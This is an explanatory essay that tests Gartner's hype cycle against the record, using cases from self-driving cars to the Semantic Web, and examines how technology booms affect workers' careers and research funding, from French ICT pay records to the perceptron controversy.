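Expert systems went from excitement to disappointment and then, where they survived, to ordinary use inside other software. Gartner's hype cycle describes roughly this course for new technologies in general, but when researchers and journalists checked it against the record, they found that most technologies don't complete it. People who lose money or work in a slump therefore can't count on the technology coming back.

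### How Gartner makes the curve

Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle in 1995, in her first year as an analyst at Gartner. She had noticed that new technologies seemed to go through the same ups and downs, and John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress* inspired her names for the stages. Gartner still uses her five stages, from the innovation trigger to the plateau of productivity. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) defines the peak as a stage when more people are using a technology but there is still more hype than proof. In the trough, early users report poor performance and low returns, and on the slope some of them begin to see benefits.

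Fenn combined a bell curve of excitement, which climbs quickly and then falls, with an S-curve of maturity, because technologies tend to improve slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. The trough comes when the excitement has gone but the technology doesn't yet work very well. If two technologies cause the same excitement but only one matures, only that one recovers from the trough in this model.

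| Year (all scores invented) | Excitement | Maturity, if it succeeds | Total | Maturity, if it stalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 5 | 85 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |

For the first three years, nobody could tell the success from the failure by looking at the totals. Fenn's hype cycle chart shows only the success. The book chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* points out that ordinary economic cycles go up and down, whereas Fenn's includes a "resurrection".

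Gartner's analysts decide where a technology goes on the curve by arguing about the evidence, without a formula. They look at financial forecasts, press coverage, briefings from suppliers, conversations with clients and sometimes Google Trends. One analyst called the final position a "judgment call". Each dot on the chart can have a different owner, and another analyst said that 400 people might take part in negotiating a chart.

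One analyst said that Gartner never moves a technology's dot backwards on its hype cycle chart, because that would mean admitting a mistake. But in 2024 Gartner did move the dot back for cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet. Virtualization Review's *Research Firm Doubles Down on AI Disillusionment* (2024) quotes Gartner's explanation that many new services based on generative AI had come to market. The same label therefore covered different products than before.

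Gartner sells this research. It makes more than 130 hype cycles a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. WHYY's *Believe the hype* puts the price of a full report at $7,500 and names entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds as the main buyers. In the legal notice under the 2024 chart, Gartner tells readers not to treat its opinions as statements of fact.

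Fenn first meant the chart as a warning to buyers. According to *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, Gartner over time came to use it as a guide to timing, with the trough as a potentially good moment to act. One analyst described large American banks that set their innovation budgets partly by the charts, and another said that suppliers sometimes change their plans accordingly. The charts may therefore cause some of the rises and falls they are supposed to record.

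### How often technologies complete the course

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies to see what had become of the entries. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, a way of organising software that is now commonplace. It also included "emergent computing", which vanished, and speech recognition, which seemed almost ready but took decades longer.

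Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 listed more than 200 technologies, and over 50 appeared in only one year. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well". Mullany thought that no more than a handful of the technologies had followed the cycle even roughly as predicted.

Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert, who study innovation, published a more academic test the same year in *The hype cycle model*. They searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of the pattern and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested that researchers keep studying peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but not necessarily with Gartner's model.

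The most useful numbers come from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended Mullany's work with decades of Gartner's placements and its own calculations. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that entered the trough, six in ten never came out. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, only about half reached the trough.

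Some technologies became popular without a crash. The Economist gives cloud computing, solar power and social media as examples. Others, such as carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home, were hyped and haven't recovered. David Gerard, a blogger who thinks the curve has no empirical basis, adds the smartphone, which Gartner placed on its slope of enlightenment in 2006 without ever having placed it at the peak.

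These estimates are rough. The Economist didn't publish the number of technologies or its rule for deciding that one had recovered. The Economist and Mullany also both relied on Gartner's charts, which could bias their estimates in either direction. Analysts expect technologies to move from left to right on the chart, which should make complete cycles look more common than they are. But Gartner has also limited technologies to three years on a chart to make room for new ones, so one that disappears hasn't necessarily failed. For example, Gartner dropped "big data" in 2015, but companies kept collecting data.

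Even with generous allowances for error, a fifth is a long way from a general rule.

### Why recovery looks certain

Suppose ten technologies enter the trough and four recover, as The Economist's estimate implies. Twenty years later, people use those four every day, and hardly anyone remembers the other six. Anyone who draws a curve using only well-known technologies will find that recovery always follows disappointment, because the sample leaves out the failures.

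In a talk on Gartner's website, one of its analysts admits that a technology sometimes reaches the trough and "never comes out". But the hype cycle curve doesn't show this outcome. Neither does the description of a technology's life cycle that Gartner gives with its 2025 chart, which goes from unmet expectations to gradual innovation and then to real understanding.

The difference matters to anyone who invests during the trough. Suppose a company puts $1 million into each of the ten technologies and gets back $2 million from each one that recovers and nothing from the rest. It would double its money if all ten recovered, but with four recoveries it would get back only $8 million of the $10 million it spent.

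A count of failures can mislead too, because it depends on when the counting stops. In 2005 neural networks would have looked like a failed technology, but seven years later they set off the deep learning boom. AI as a whole has had several rounds of excitement and despair, which a curve with one peak and one trough can't show.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars follow the curve better than most technologies. Gartner put them at the peak in 2015. Ford and General Motors then set deadlines that they missed. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, and in 2017 General Motors said it would start a driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019.

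In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing driverless-car technology for both, and it closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. GM's subsidiary Cruise put driverless taxis on the road in San Francisco, but in October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permit. GM gave up on the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

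Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened fully driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, when much of the excitement had gone. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its use grew during the years when two of its largest rivals shut down. It helped that Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could cover years of losses with Google's advertising profits.

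Driverless cars seem to be on the slope of enlightenment, though with setbacks. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

Self-driving cars are still some way from the plateau. Uber's customers took about 3.5 billion trips, including deliveries, in one quarter of 2025, or roughly 270 million a week. That is more than 500 times Waymo's weekly figure. Eleven years had already passed since the peak, far more than Gartner's usual three to five years for the whole cycle.

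The hype cycle describes a technology as a whole, but investors and engineers have to choose a particular company. An investor who bought in during the 2022 trough, believing that self-driving cars were bound to recover, would have been right about the technology but could still have lost their entire investment by choosing Cruise.

### The Semantic Web

In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, described a plan for its next stage, the Semantic Web, in a Scientific American article with James Hendler and Ora Lassila. People had written web pages for other people to read, so a program had no reliable way to tell that "9–5" on a clinic's page meant its opening hours. On the Semantic Web, the clinic would label each fact in a formal language, with shared definitions of terms such as "doctor" and "appointment". Programs would then use logical rules to combine facts from many sites.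 In the article's main example, software agents arrange a course of physical therapy for a woman by checking her insurance, the distance to each clinic and her children's schedules.

The Semantic Web revived symbolic AI on the scale of the whole web. DARPA funded work on the languages it needed through a programme that Hendler managed. Most chronologies of AI skip from expert systems to deep learning, perhaps because the Semantic Web had no stock market bubble of its own and no famous bankruptcies.

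The Semantic Web ran into much the same trouble as the expert system shells of the 1980s. Somebody had to write the labels and keep them up to date, and much of the benefit went to other people. A shop that labelled its prices carefully might only be helping its customers find a cheaper shop. In *The Semantic Web Revisited* (2006), Berners-Lee and two colleagues admitted that the idea remained "largely unrealized".

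Parts of the Semantic Web later came back under other names. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a simpler set of labels. This time website owners had a reason to add the labels, because search engines could use them to make those sites' listings more attractive. Within about five years, Schema.org's designers found its labels on 31% of a sample of 10 billion pages. In 2012 Google introduced its Knowledge Graph, a large database of linked facts about people, places and things, and Gartner now describes knowledge graphs as reaching the plateau of productivity. Software agents that can book appointments have also arrived, but they use language models, which can read a clinic's page without labels.

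The Semantic Web went through the whole hype cycle, over about two decades, if knowledge graphs count as the same technology. Otherwise, it belongs with the six in ten technologies that never came out of the trough. Anyone who counts recoveries has to make a similar decision for many of the technologies on the list, and The Economist's estimate could change a lot if someone else made those decisions.

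### Generative AI in the trough

In August 2024 The Economist ran a headline saying that AI was losing hype, but the evidence for this was much thinner than the evidence about hype cycles. The share prices of the Western companies leading in AI had fallen 10% from their July peak, and the proportion of American businesses using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%. Investment and use both kept growing fast afterwards, so neither drop was the start of a collapse. The article was right that a recovery isn't guaranteed, but these drops were too small to require one.

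Gartner first listed generative AI on its hype cycle in 2020 and by August 2024 had it past the peak and entering the trough, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner's 2025 chart for AI put it in the trough, according to Security World Market's *The hype cycle for AI now goes beyond Gen AI*. In November 2025, Gartner's *3Q25 High Tech Roundup* (2025) warned that AI products and services would fall deeper into the trough, along with their suppliers, unless the people in charge of those products acted.

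Yet in September 2026 Gartner itself forecast that the world would spend $2.7 trillion on AI that year, 49.5% more than in 2025 (Kitson, 2026, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*).

The placing and the spending forecast can both be right, because the curve is supposed to measure expectations. Gartner had some evidence that expectations had fallen. According to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025), the average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of the people leading AI work thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. But if spending can grow by half while a technology is in the trough, the placing doesn't much help a researcher or startup predict whether funding is about to run out. The November warning did address suppliers, but its "unless" condition makes it hard to disprove.

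Gartner has since made the question harder to answer by splitting generative AI into separate technologies, some of which give reason for optimism and others for scepticism. BigDATAwire noticed that generative AI was missing from a 2025 chart, though it had appeared in the previous year's version. By May 2026 Gartner had a separate chart for 30 generative AI technologies, and Digital Today reported that none had reached the plateau, though applications such as coding assistants were climbing the slope. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* expects virtual assistants and applications to reach the plateau soon. Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the peak in its August 2025 chart, and Gartner (2026) expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

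## What booms do to the careers of those who join them

People who join an industry during a technology boom may not recover from the collapse, even when the technology does. Nobody kept track of most of the engineers who lost their jobs at Symbolics and its rivals in the 1980s. For the next technology boom, in the late 1990s, researchers used French pay records to follow people for about fifteen years. Those who started in the booming industry earned more than their contemporaries at first but less later on, even though employment in the industry had picked up again by then.

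### Fifteen years of French pay records

The economists Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray studied people who took their first job in information and communication technology (ICT), which includes software, computing services and electronics. *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), the latest version of their work, reports "sizeable long-term earnings losses" among highly skilled people who joined ICT during the boom. Hombert puts the loss at 6% in his website summary. An earlier version, *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (2019), contains the detailed checks.

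French employers have to report what they pay each employee. For people born in October of an even-numbered year, about one in 24, the records include a personal identifier that lets researchers follow them from job to job. Hombert and Matray used the records from 1994 to 2015 to study skilled workers, mostly managers and professionals, who had taken their first full-time job by age 30.

In 1996, 17.5% of these newcomers started in ICT. The share rose to 31% in 1999 and fell back to 19% by 2004. Few older workers changed industry, so nearly all of the extra skilled staff who joined during the boom were at the very start of their careers.

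The boom cohort consists of people who started work between 1998 and 2001. Hombert and Matray compared those who began in ICT with those who began in other sectors in the same years, controlling for sex, age and type of job.

| Year | Pay of people who started in ICT, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| First year of work | 4.6% higher |
| 2002 | 3.0% higher |
| 2006 | 2.5% lower |
| 2010 | 5.1% lower |
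| 2015 | 6.2% lower |

*Beware of tech bubbles* (2020), Hombert and Matray's summary for general readers, gives the last figure as almost 7%, well within the margin of error.

The ICT group's pay kept rising, but more slowly than that of the others, who overtook them in about 2005. Hombert and Matray calculate that by 2015 the ICT group had earned 4.3% less in total, or about €18,400, despite its early advantage. They gave less weight to earnings in later years, as an investor would.

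Pay growth lagged about as much among the most successful people in the ICT group as among the least successful, so there is no sign in the records that a few startup millionaires made the gamble worthwhile on average. Because the records cover only wages, Hombert and Matray also tried adding company profits to the chief executive's pay or dividing them among the skilled staff, and the result hardly changed. Neither method would include an employee's gains from selling shares at the top of the market in 2000, though, and anyone who moved to California disappeared from the data.

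### Why the crash doesn't explain it

The ICT group's pay grew more slowly mostly for reasons other than people losing their jobs in the crash and having to accept worse ones. The group was 4.6 percentage points more likely than the others to move to a lower-paid job within four years. But over the whole period its pay grew by 10.5 percentage points less, and Hombert and Matray found that job loss accounted for at most 0.7 points of that. Even among people who stayed with their first employer until 2015, pay grew by 8.1 points less in the ICT group than outside it.

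Another possibility is that the boom attracted weaker recruits, whose limits became obvious only when employers could be choosy again. Hombert and Matray tested this with people who had joined ICT between 1994 and 1996, before the boom. They also used people who joined after the crash to test whether ICT had become a badly paid industry.

| First job | Pay in ICT at the start | Pay in 2015 of those who started in ICT |
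|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | About the same as elsewhere | 6.2% lower |
| 1998–2001 | 4.6% higher | 6.2% lower |
| 2003–2005 | 2.2% lower | No significant difference |

Weak recruits can't be the reason the boom cohort fell behind, because people who joined before the boom fell just as far. Low pay across the industry can't be the reason either, because those who joined after the crash caught up with their contemporaries. These later recruits had been working for less time by 2015, but the boom cohort was already 5.1% behind at the same stage of their careers.

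The remaining explanation is the skills people picked up during the boom. Almost all the loss fell on people in technical jobs. Those who started in ICT in management or business jobs did about as well as managers who started in other sectors. The loss was also larger in companies with a higher proportion of technical staff, but only within ICT.

Hombert and Matray therefore blame skill obsolescence. When a technology changes quickly, what a young engineer learns about it soon loses value. Someone who spent 1999 mastering web tools had less to offer by 2005 than a new graduate who had learned the newer ones, while a sales manager's knowledge of customers was still useful. Obsolescence would also explain why the 1994–1996 group did badly, since they had spent the same years learning the same tools.

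The explanation rests partly on ruling out alternatives, because the records contain job titles and pay but not workers' skills. *Expertise at Work* (2024), a study of changes to Germany's official training courses, gives it some support. It found that, in occupations exposed to new technology, people with updated training earned up to 5.5% more, while pay fell for the oldest workers already in those occupations.

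A skill can also lose value by becoming common. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo argue that skilled workers have an advantage in learning new technologies, but that this advantage fades as the technologies become standardised and other workers can use them. An engineer's knowledge could then remain correct but no longer earn high pay.

The 2026 version adds that, during the boom, investors gave disproportionately more money to companies whose workers would later lose the most productivity. Hombert reports that the long-run loss was concentrated in the companies that received the most capital. The earlier version found that the loss was no smaller at companies with fast-growing sales or at the French offices of American firms.

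### The cobweb cycle

Booms also affect how many people train for an occupation. The economist Richard Freeman described one way this can go wrong in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). Training an engineer takes about four years, so employers who suddenly need more can only bid up the pay of existing engineers. Students see the high pay and enrol. Four years later they graduate at once and pay drops. The lower pay discourages the next group of students, which leads to another shortage.

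Suppose a country has 100,000 engineers who earn $60,000 each. A new space programme permanently increases demand, and pay jumps to $90,000. For every extra $1,000 of pay, another 1,000 people become engineers, and every extra 1,000 engineers lowers pay by $500.

| Year (all figures invented) | Engineers | Pay | Students' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $90,000 | Many enrol |
| 4 | 130,000 | $75,000 | Too few enrol |
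| 8 | 115,000 | $82,500 | Slightly too many enrol |
| 12 | 122,500 | $78,750 | Slightly too few enrol |

Plotted on a graph of pay against the number of engineers, these steps spiral inwards like a cobweb, towards 120,000 engineers earning $80,000.

The students who enrolled in year 0 expected to earn $90,000 but got $75,000 because of a glut of engineers, even though the government never cut the space programme. If it had cancelled the programme just as they graduated, the glut would have been much worse and their pay would have been only $45,000, well below what engineers earned before the boom.

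Employers can shorten the cycle by recruiting abroad. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) estimates that temporary visas let American companies add engineers within about a year, which makes the swings faster and smaller.

#### Do students look ahead?

Freeman's students assume that today's pay will last. A cleverer student in year 0 would realise that thousands of others had seen the same salaries. If every student reasoned this way, only 20,000 more people would enrol, pay would settle at $80,000 after four years, and there would be no cycle.

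Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students look ahead fits American data on engineers reasonably well. In their model, high enrolment discourages new students, who expect to compete with everyone already studying. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments shouldn't subsidise training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future than students do.

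*Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, a thesis, extended Freeman's model to 1986 and found that it too tracked enrolment accurately. Both models can fit the engineering figures, so a good fit isn't enough to choose between them.

The job market is probably hardest to predict for people taking doctorates. Participants at a workshop where Rosen and Ryoo presented their model pointed out that a doctorate takes much longer than a first degree and that turning points in demand are hard to forecast, according to *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, the National Academies account of the workshop. Research grants also pay for graduate students because laboratories need their work, whether or not anyone will need them afterwards. Students who overrate their chances may enrol even if they know most graduates will do badly.

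### Computer science students after 2000

The dot-com crash is a fairly good test of the cobweb cycle. In autumn 2000, 15,958 new students chose to major in computer science at American departments that award doctorates. By autumn 2007 the number was 7,915, according to the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008).

The number of graduates responded much more slowly. It was still rising in 2004 (Computing Research Association, *CS Bachelor's Degree Production Grows in 2004; Poised for Decline*, 2005) because students who had enrolled at the height of the boom were only then finishing. As a result, some of the largest graduating classes entered the job market several years after the crash.

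The number of bachelor's degrees fell later, by nearly 20% in one year and another 10% in the next, according to *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends from the 2007-2008 CRA Taulbee Survey*. In that second year, while degrees were still falling, the average department was already attracting 9.5% more new computer science majors. Enrolment then rose for a second year in a row, by 5.5%, as Schaffhauser (2010) reported in *Computer Science Major Counts Up Second Year in a Row*.

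Freeman's model predicts this lag of roughly four years. The Computing Research Association's *Interest in CS as a Major Drops Among Incoming Freshmen* (2005) also found that first-year students' interest accurately predicted the number of degrees awarded four or five years later. But the surveys don't show why students stayed away. They may have been responding to starting salaries, as Freeman assumed, or to news of layoffs and bankrupt startups.

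The decline lasted seven years, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that students look ahead. A student choosing a subject in 2004 could have seen that few others were choosing computer science and that competition for jobs would be weaker by 2008. Some evidently did, or the numbers would have fallen further, but most did not. French workers who entered ICT in 2003–2005 suffered no lasting loss of pay, so at least in France, shortly after the crash was a reasonable time to join.

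### Physicists around 1970

American physics had a worse collapse, because demand for physicists disappeared while universities were still producing more of them every year. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, and Physics Today (2018) report figures from the placement service that the American Institute of Physics ran for people looking for work.

| Year | Jobs listed | Applicants registered | Applicants per job |
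|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 514 | 449 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 253 | 989 | 4 |
| 1971 | 53 | 1,053 | 20 |

One placement service can't have listed every vacancy in the country, and employers with plenty of applicants had less reason to use it. But other figures from the time also suggest that jobs were scarce. In 1969, 30% of new physics PhDs looking for work had received no offers.

American universities awarded about 500 physics doctorates in 1955 and more than 1,500 in 1970. Applicants began to outnumber jobs by four to one in 1968, but the number of doctorates did not peak until 1971. By 1980 it had fallen by 47%. Doctorates in all subjects together fell by only 8% from their peak. Someone who started a physics doctorate in the mid-1960s, when jobs were plentiful, would have finished in the middle of the collapse.

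#### A number that grew on its own

The historian David Kaiser doesn't think the cobweb cycle explains this very well. He points out that, after decades of work, neither Freeman's model nor its successors have accurately forecast supply or demand for scientists and engineers. He compares the physics boom to a speculative bubble, in which hype attracts attention and then money, which seems to confirm the hype.

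His main example is a statistic from the 1950s. Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, found that the Soviet Union seemed to be producing two to three times as many graduates in science and engineering as the United States. DeWitt warned that many of them were correspondence students who mailed in their homework and never used a laboratory. His figure also combined engineering with agriculture and health, and left out science and mathematics. In physics, his own tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

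Newspapers and officials repeated the ratio without the warnings. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, physicists used the ratio to ask for more money. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, quoted it in speeches without knowing where it came from.

Congress responded to Sputnik in 1958 with the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education. It paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities awarded only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. In Britain, which passed no such law, Sputnik caused no new surge in physics doctorates.

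The money began to disappear about ten years later. The Pentagon started to doubt that university research was worth the cost, relations with the Soviet Union improved, and the economy weakened. The government also stopped letting graduate students postpone military service. Most of these changes had nothing to do with how good the physicists were or whether their research was succeeding.

#### Where the physicists went

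Many left for other fields. The National Academies later described an ageing academic community and a "continuing high outflow" of physics PhDs to related areas of science and engineering. We have no pay records for them like the French ones, so it is hard to say how much they lost, and some may well have earned more than they would have as professors.

Those who stayed often had to accept temporary research posts, which became a normal stage of a scientific career. By 2004, 67% of new physics PhDs said they would take one after graduating. At first the profession's leaders offered little sympathy. In 1969 the editor of Physics Today wrote that he would like to leave the job search "to the physicist himself". A graduate student replied that it would be dishonest to encourage people to study physics and then disown them when they couldn't find work.

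### Alarm, boom and bust

The demographer Michael Teitelbaum thinks the Sputnik episode is part of a pattern. In his 2014 book *Falling Behind?*, he describes five rounds of alarm, boom and bust in American science and engineering since the Second World War. Each begins when influential people warn that the country has too few scientists or is losing to a rival. The government provides money and universities expand. Students who responded to the alarm are still graduating when it fades or the budget stops growing.

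His most recent round began in 1998, when Congress started to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The growth ended in 2003. A doctorate in biomedical science often takes six years or more, so a student who enrolled in 1999 because laboratories were hiring would probably have graduated after they stopped expanding.

High pay attracts students in Freeman's cycle, but in Teitelbaum's a warning and a large grant can be enough, even if pay doesn't indicate a shortage. Teitelbaum found little evidence of a general shortage behind most of the warnings. Edward Feigenbaum's campaign about Japan's Fifth Generation computers fits Teitelbaum's description well, although the money it attracted went to companies as well as universities.

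Teitelbaum's pattern explains busts better than it predicts them, because a list of alarms that ended badly doesn't show how many others had little effect or led to lasting jobs. A student can still use the pattern to ask whether employers are already paying more for a skill or someone is only predicting that they will.

### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

A forecast can also persuade people to avoid an occupation that turns out well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

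Those ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000. That was 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so the real increase was closer to a tenth. Even so, the occupation is far from being in decline.

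Hinton later said he had been talking only about reading images and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was right that programs would become very good at reading scans. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures. If AI makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals may order more of them.

Training a radiologist takes at least five years after medical school, so anyone who followed Hinton's advice in 2016 was betting on the job market of 2021 and later. If many students had followed it, hospitals would have had an even worse shortage, and those who ignored him would have earned still more. This would have been a cobweb cycle that began with a shortage instead of a glut, set off by a forecast instead of a pay cut.

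This doesn't guarantee that radiology is safe for someone who starts training now and hopes to work until the 2060s, because the technology is much better than it was in 2016. But the radiologists' experience shows that a correct forecast of what machines will be able to do can still be a bad guide to how many people will have jobs.

### What applies to people entering AI now

Technical skills age quickly in a boom, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. AI methods are changing at least as fast as web technology did in the 1990s, so an engineer's expertise in one company's current tools may be worth little in five years. Mathematics, statistics and the ability to design a good experiment should last longer, though this can't be confirmed from Hombert and Matray's data, which don't distinguish between kinds of technical knowledge.

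The delay caused by training should apply to AI too. Someone who begins a four-year degree in 2026 because AI jobs pay well will be looking for one in 2030, along with everyone else who enrolled for the same reason. A working programmer who retrains in six months takes a much smaller risk.

People in business jobs are less certain to escape this time. In the 1990s, new tools replaced old ones, and managers' skills were largely unaffected. AI systems can now write reports, analyse sales and deal with customers, so they may reduce the value of business skills as well. They also do part of the work of building AI, which could make technical skills lose value even faster than they did in France.

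Pay also differs. The French newcomers started with a pay advantage of only about 5% and earned less later. Suppose two people could each earn $100,000 a year outside AI. One joins an AI company that pays 5% more for five years, and the other joins one that pays 30% more for five years. After that, both earn 6% less than they would have elsewhere.

| Gain or loss compared with a career outside AI (all figures invented) | Starting pay 5% higher | Starting pay 30% higher |
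|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | $25,000 ahead | $150,000 ahead |
| After 15 years | $35,000 behind | $90,000 ahead |
| After 30 years | $125,000 behind | Level |

Someone with a very generous offer could therefore suffer the full French loss and still be better off for most of their career, especially if they saved the extra money. The risk is much greater for someone who accepts an ordinary salary at a startup in the hope that AI experience will benefit them later.

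The French study may also understate what a crash would do elsewhere. French law makes it fairly difficult to dismiss permanent staff, so some of the damage may have appeared as slow pay growth instead of unemployment. American companies can lay people off much more easily, so a crash there might hurt people through lost jobs, a harm that barely appears in the French records.

Doctoral students face a different risk. Many of the physicists of 1970 had trained for work that depended, directly or indirectly, on one government's defence budget, and in 1965 they could not have known that it would shrink. An AI doctorate is useful to many more employers. But students who specialise in work that only a handful of the largest AI companies can afford are in a similar position, and for them the 1971 placement figures are probably a better guide to their risk than a 6% loss of pay.

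## What a loss of funding does to the research itself

A physicist who lost a post in 1970 could move to another field, but the research stopped unless somebody else took it up. Neural networks are an example of an idea that survived a loss of funding. Researchers who worked on them lost most of their American support in the 1960s and spent two decades outside mainstream AI, but their approach is now the basis of almost everything people call AI.

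### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). It had a crude camera with 400 light sensors, and their signals passed through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. During training, the machine raised some weights and lowered others until its answers matched the examples.

In July 1958, Rosenblatt showed reporters a simulation that had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence" (quoted in Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Rosenblatt later blamed the press for the excitement, though he himself had predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their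 names.

He was more careful in his technical work. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems. He also admitted that the perceptron compared shapes by how much they overlapped, so it couldn't recognize a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights had severe limits. For instance, it had trouble telling whether a figure was all in one piece, or whether the number of dots in a picture was odd or even.

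The smallest version of the odd-or-even problem has two inputs, each 1 (on) or 0 (off). The machine should answer yes if exactly one is on. Suppose it multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results and answers yes if the total is greater than a threshold *t*.

| Inputs that are on | Correct answer | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| First only | Yes | *a* > *t* |
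| Second only | Yes | *b* > *t* |
| Both | No | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

The two middle rows mean that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is zero or more, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*. That contradicts the last row, so no weights will work, however long the machine trains.

A second layer solves the problem. One intermediate unit can switch on when at least one input is on, and another when both are. The output unit then switches on if the first intermediate unit is on and the second is off. But nobody had a good way to train the intermediate units, because the examples give only the correct final output. Rosenblatt had put this training problem on his list in 1962. Minsky and Papert based their view that larger networks were useless on what they called an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", not on a proof.

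### How far the book caused the decline

Seymour Papert didn't take entirely seriously the usual story that *Perceptrons*, his book with Marvin Minsky, killed neural network research. In *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert, he calls the standard history, in which he plays a part, "a romantic story" that sounds like a fairy tale.

In 1989, Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that the three main American projects were in trouble before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, where its training method worked well. The group at SRI ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and turned to robotics. It built the robot Shakey, then lost its funding again when DARPA gave up on robots in the 1970s.

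Rosenblatt kept working, but on a small scale. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, recalled that the office had about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book because he wasn't promising a large practical benefit.

Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell, gave a different account after Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. He said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield amendment. The two accounts may cover different grants, since Rosenblatt also studied memory in rats and ways to detect planets around other stars. But Congress didn't pass the amendment until late 1969, so it can't explain why Rosenblatt had trouble raising money before then.

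The book's publication date isn't a very good test of its influence, though, because Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and he and Papert started their joint project around 1963. One of their reasons was that neural network researchers, as Minsky told Olazaran, "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" without getting anywhere. Early neural network researchers confirmed that Minsky and Papert's arguments had hurt them by the mid-1960s.

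The book probably did more to keep people from coming back. Minsky said in 1981 that it had put a stop to papers on perceptrons, partly because he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people took the proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* to discredit all neural networks because symbolic AI already had the money and the authority. This is plausible, since the proofs didn't justify that conclusion. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block complained in a 1970 review that the book covered only the simplest kind of perceptron. But Olazaran starts from the view that technical merit can't settle a scientific controversy by itself, so he was always likely to emphasise power and rhetoric.

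Hardware was also an obstacle. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, doubted that a bigger machine would have achieved much with the electronics of the time. More money might have produced a training method sooner, but researchers would still have had to wait for computers that could run the networks.

### Twenty years outside AI

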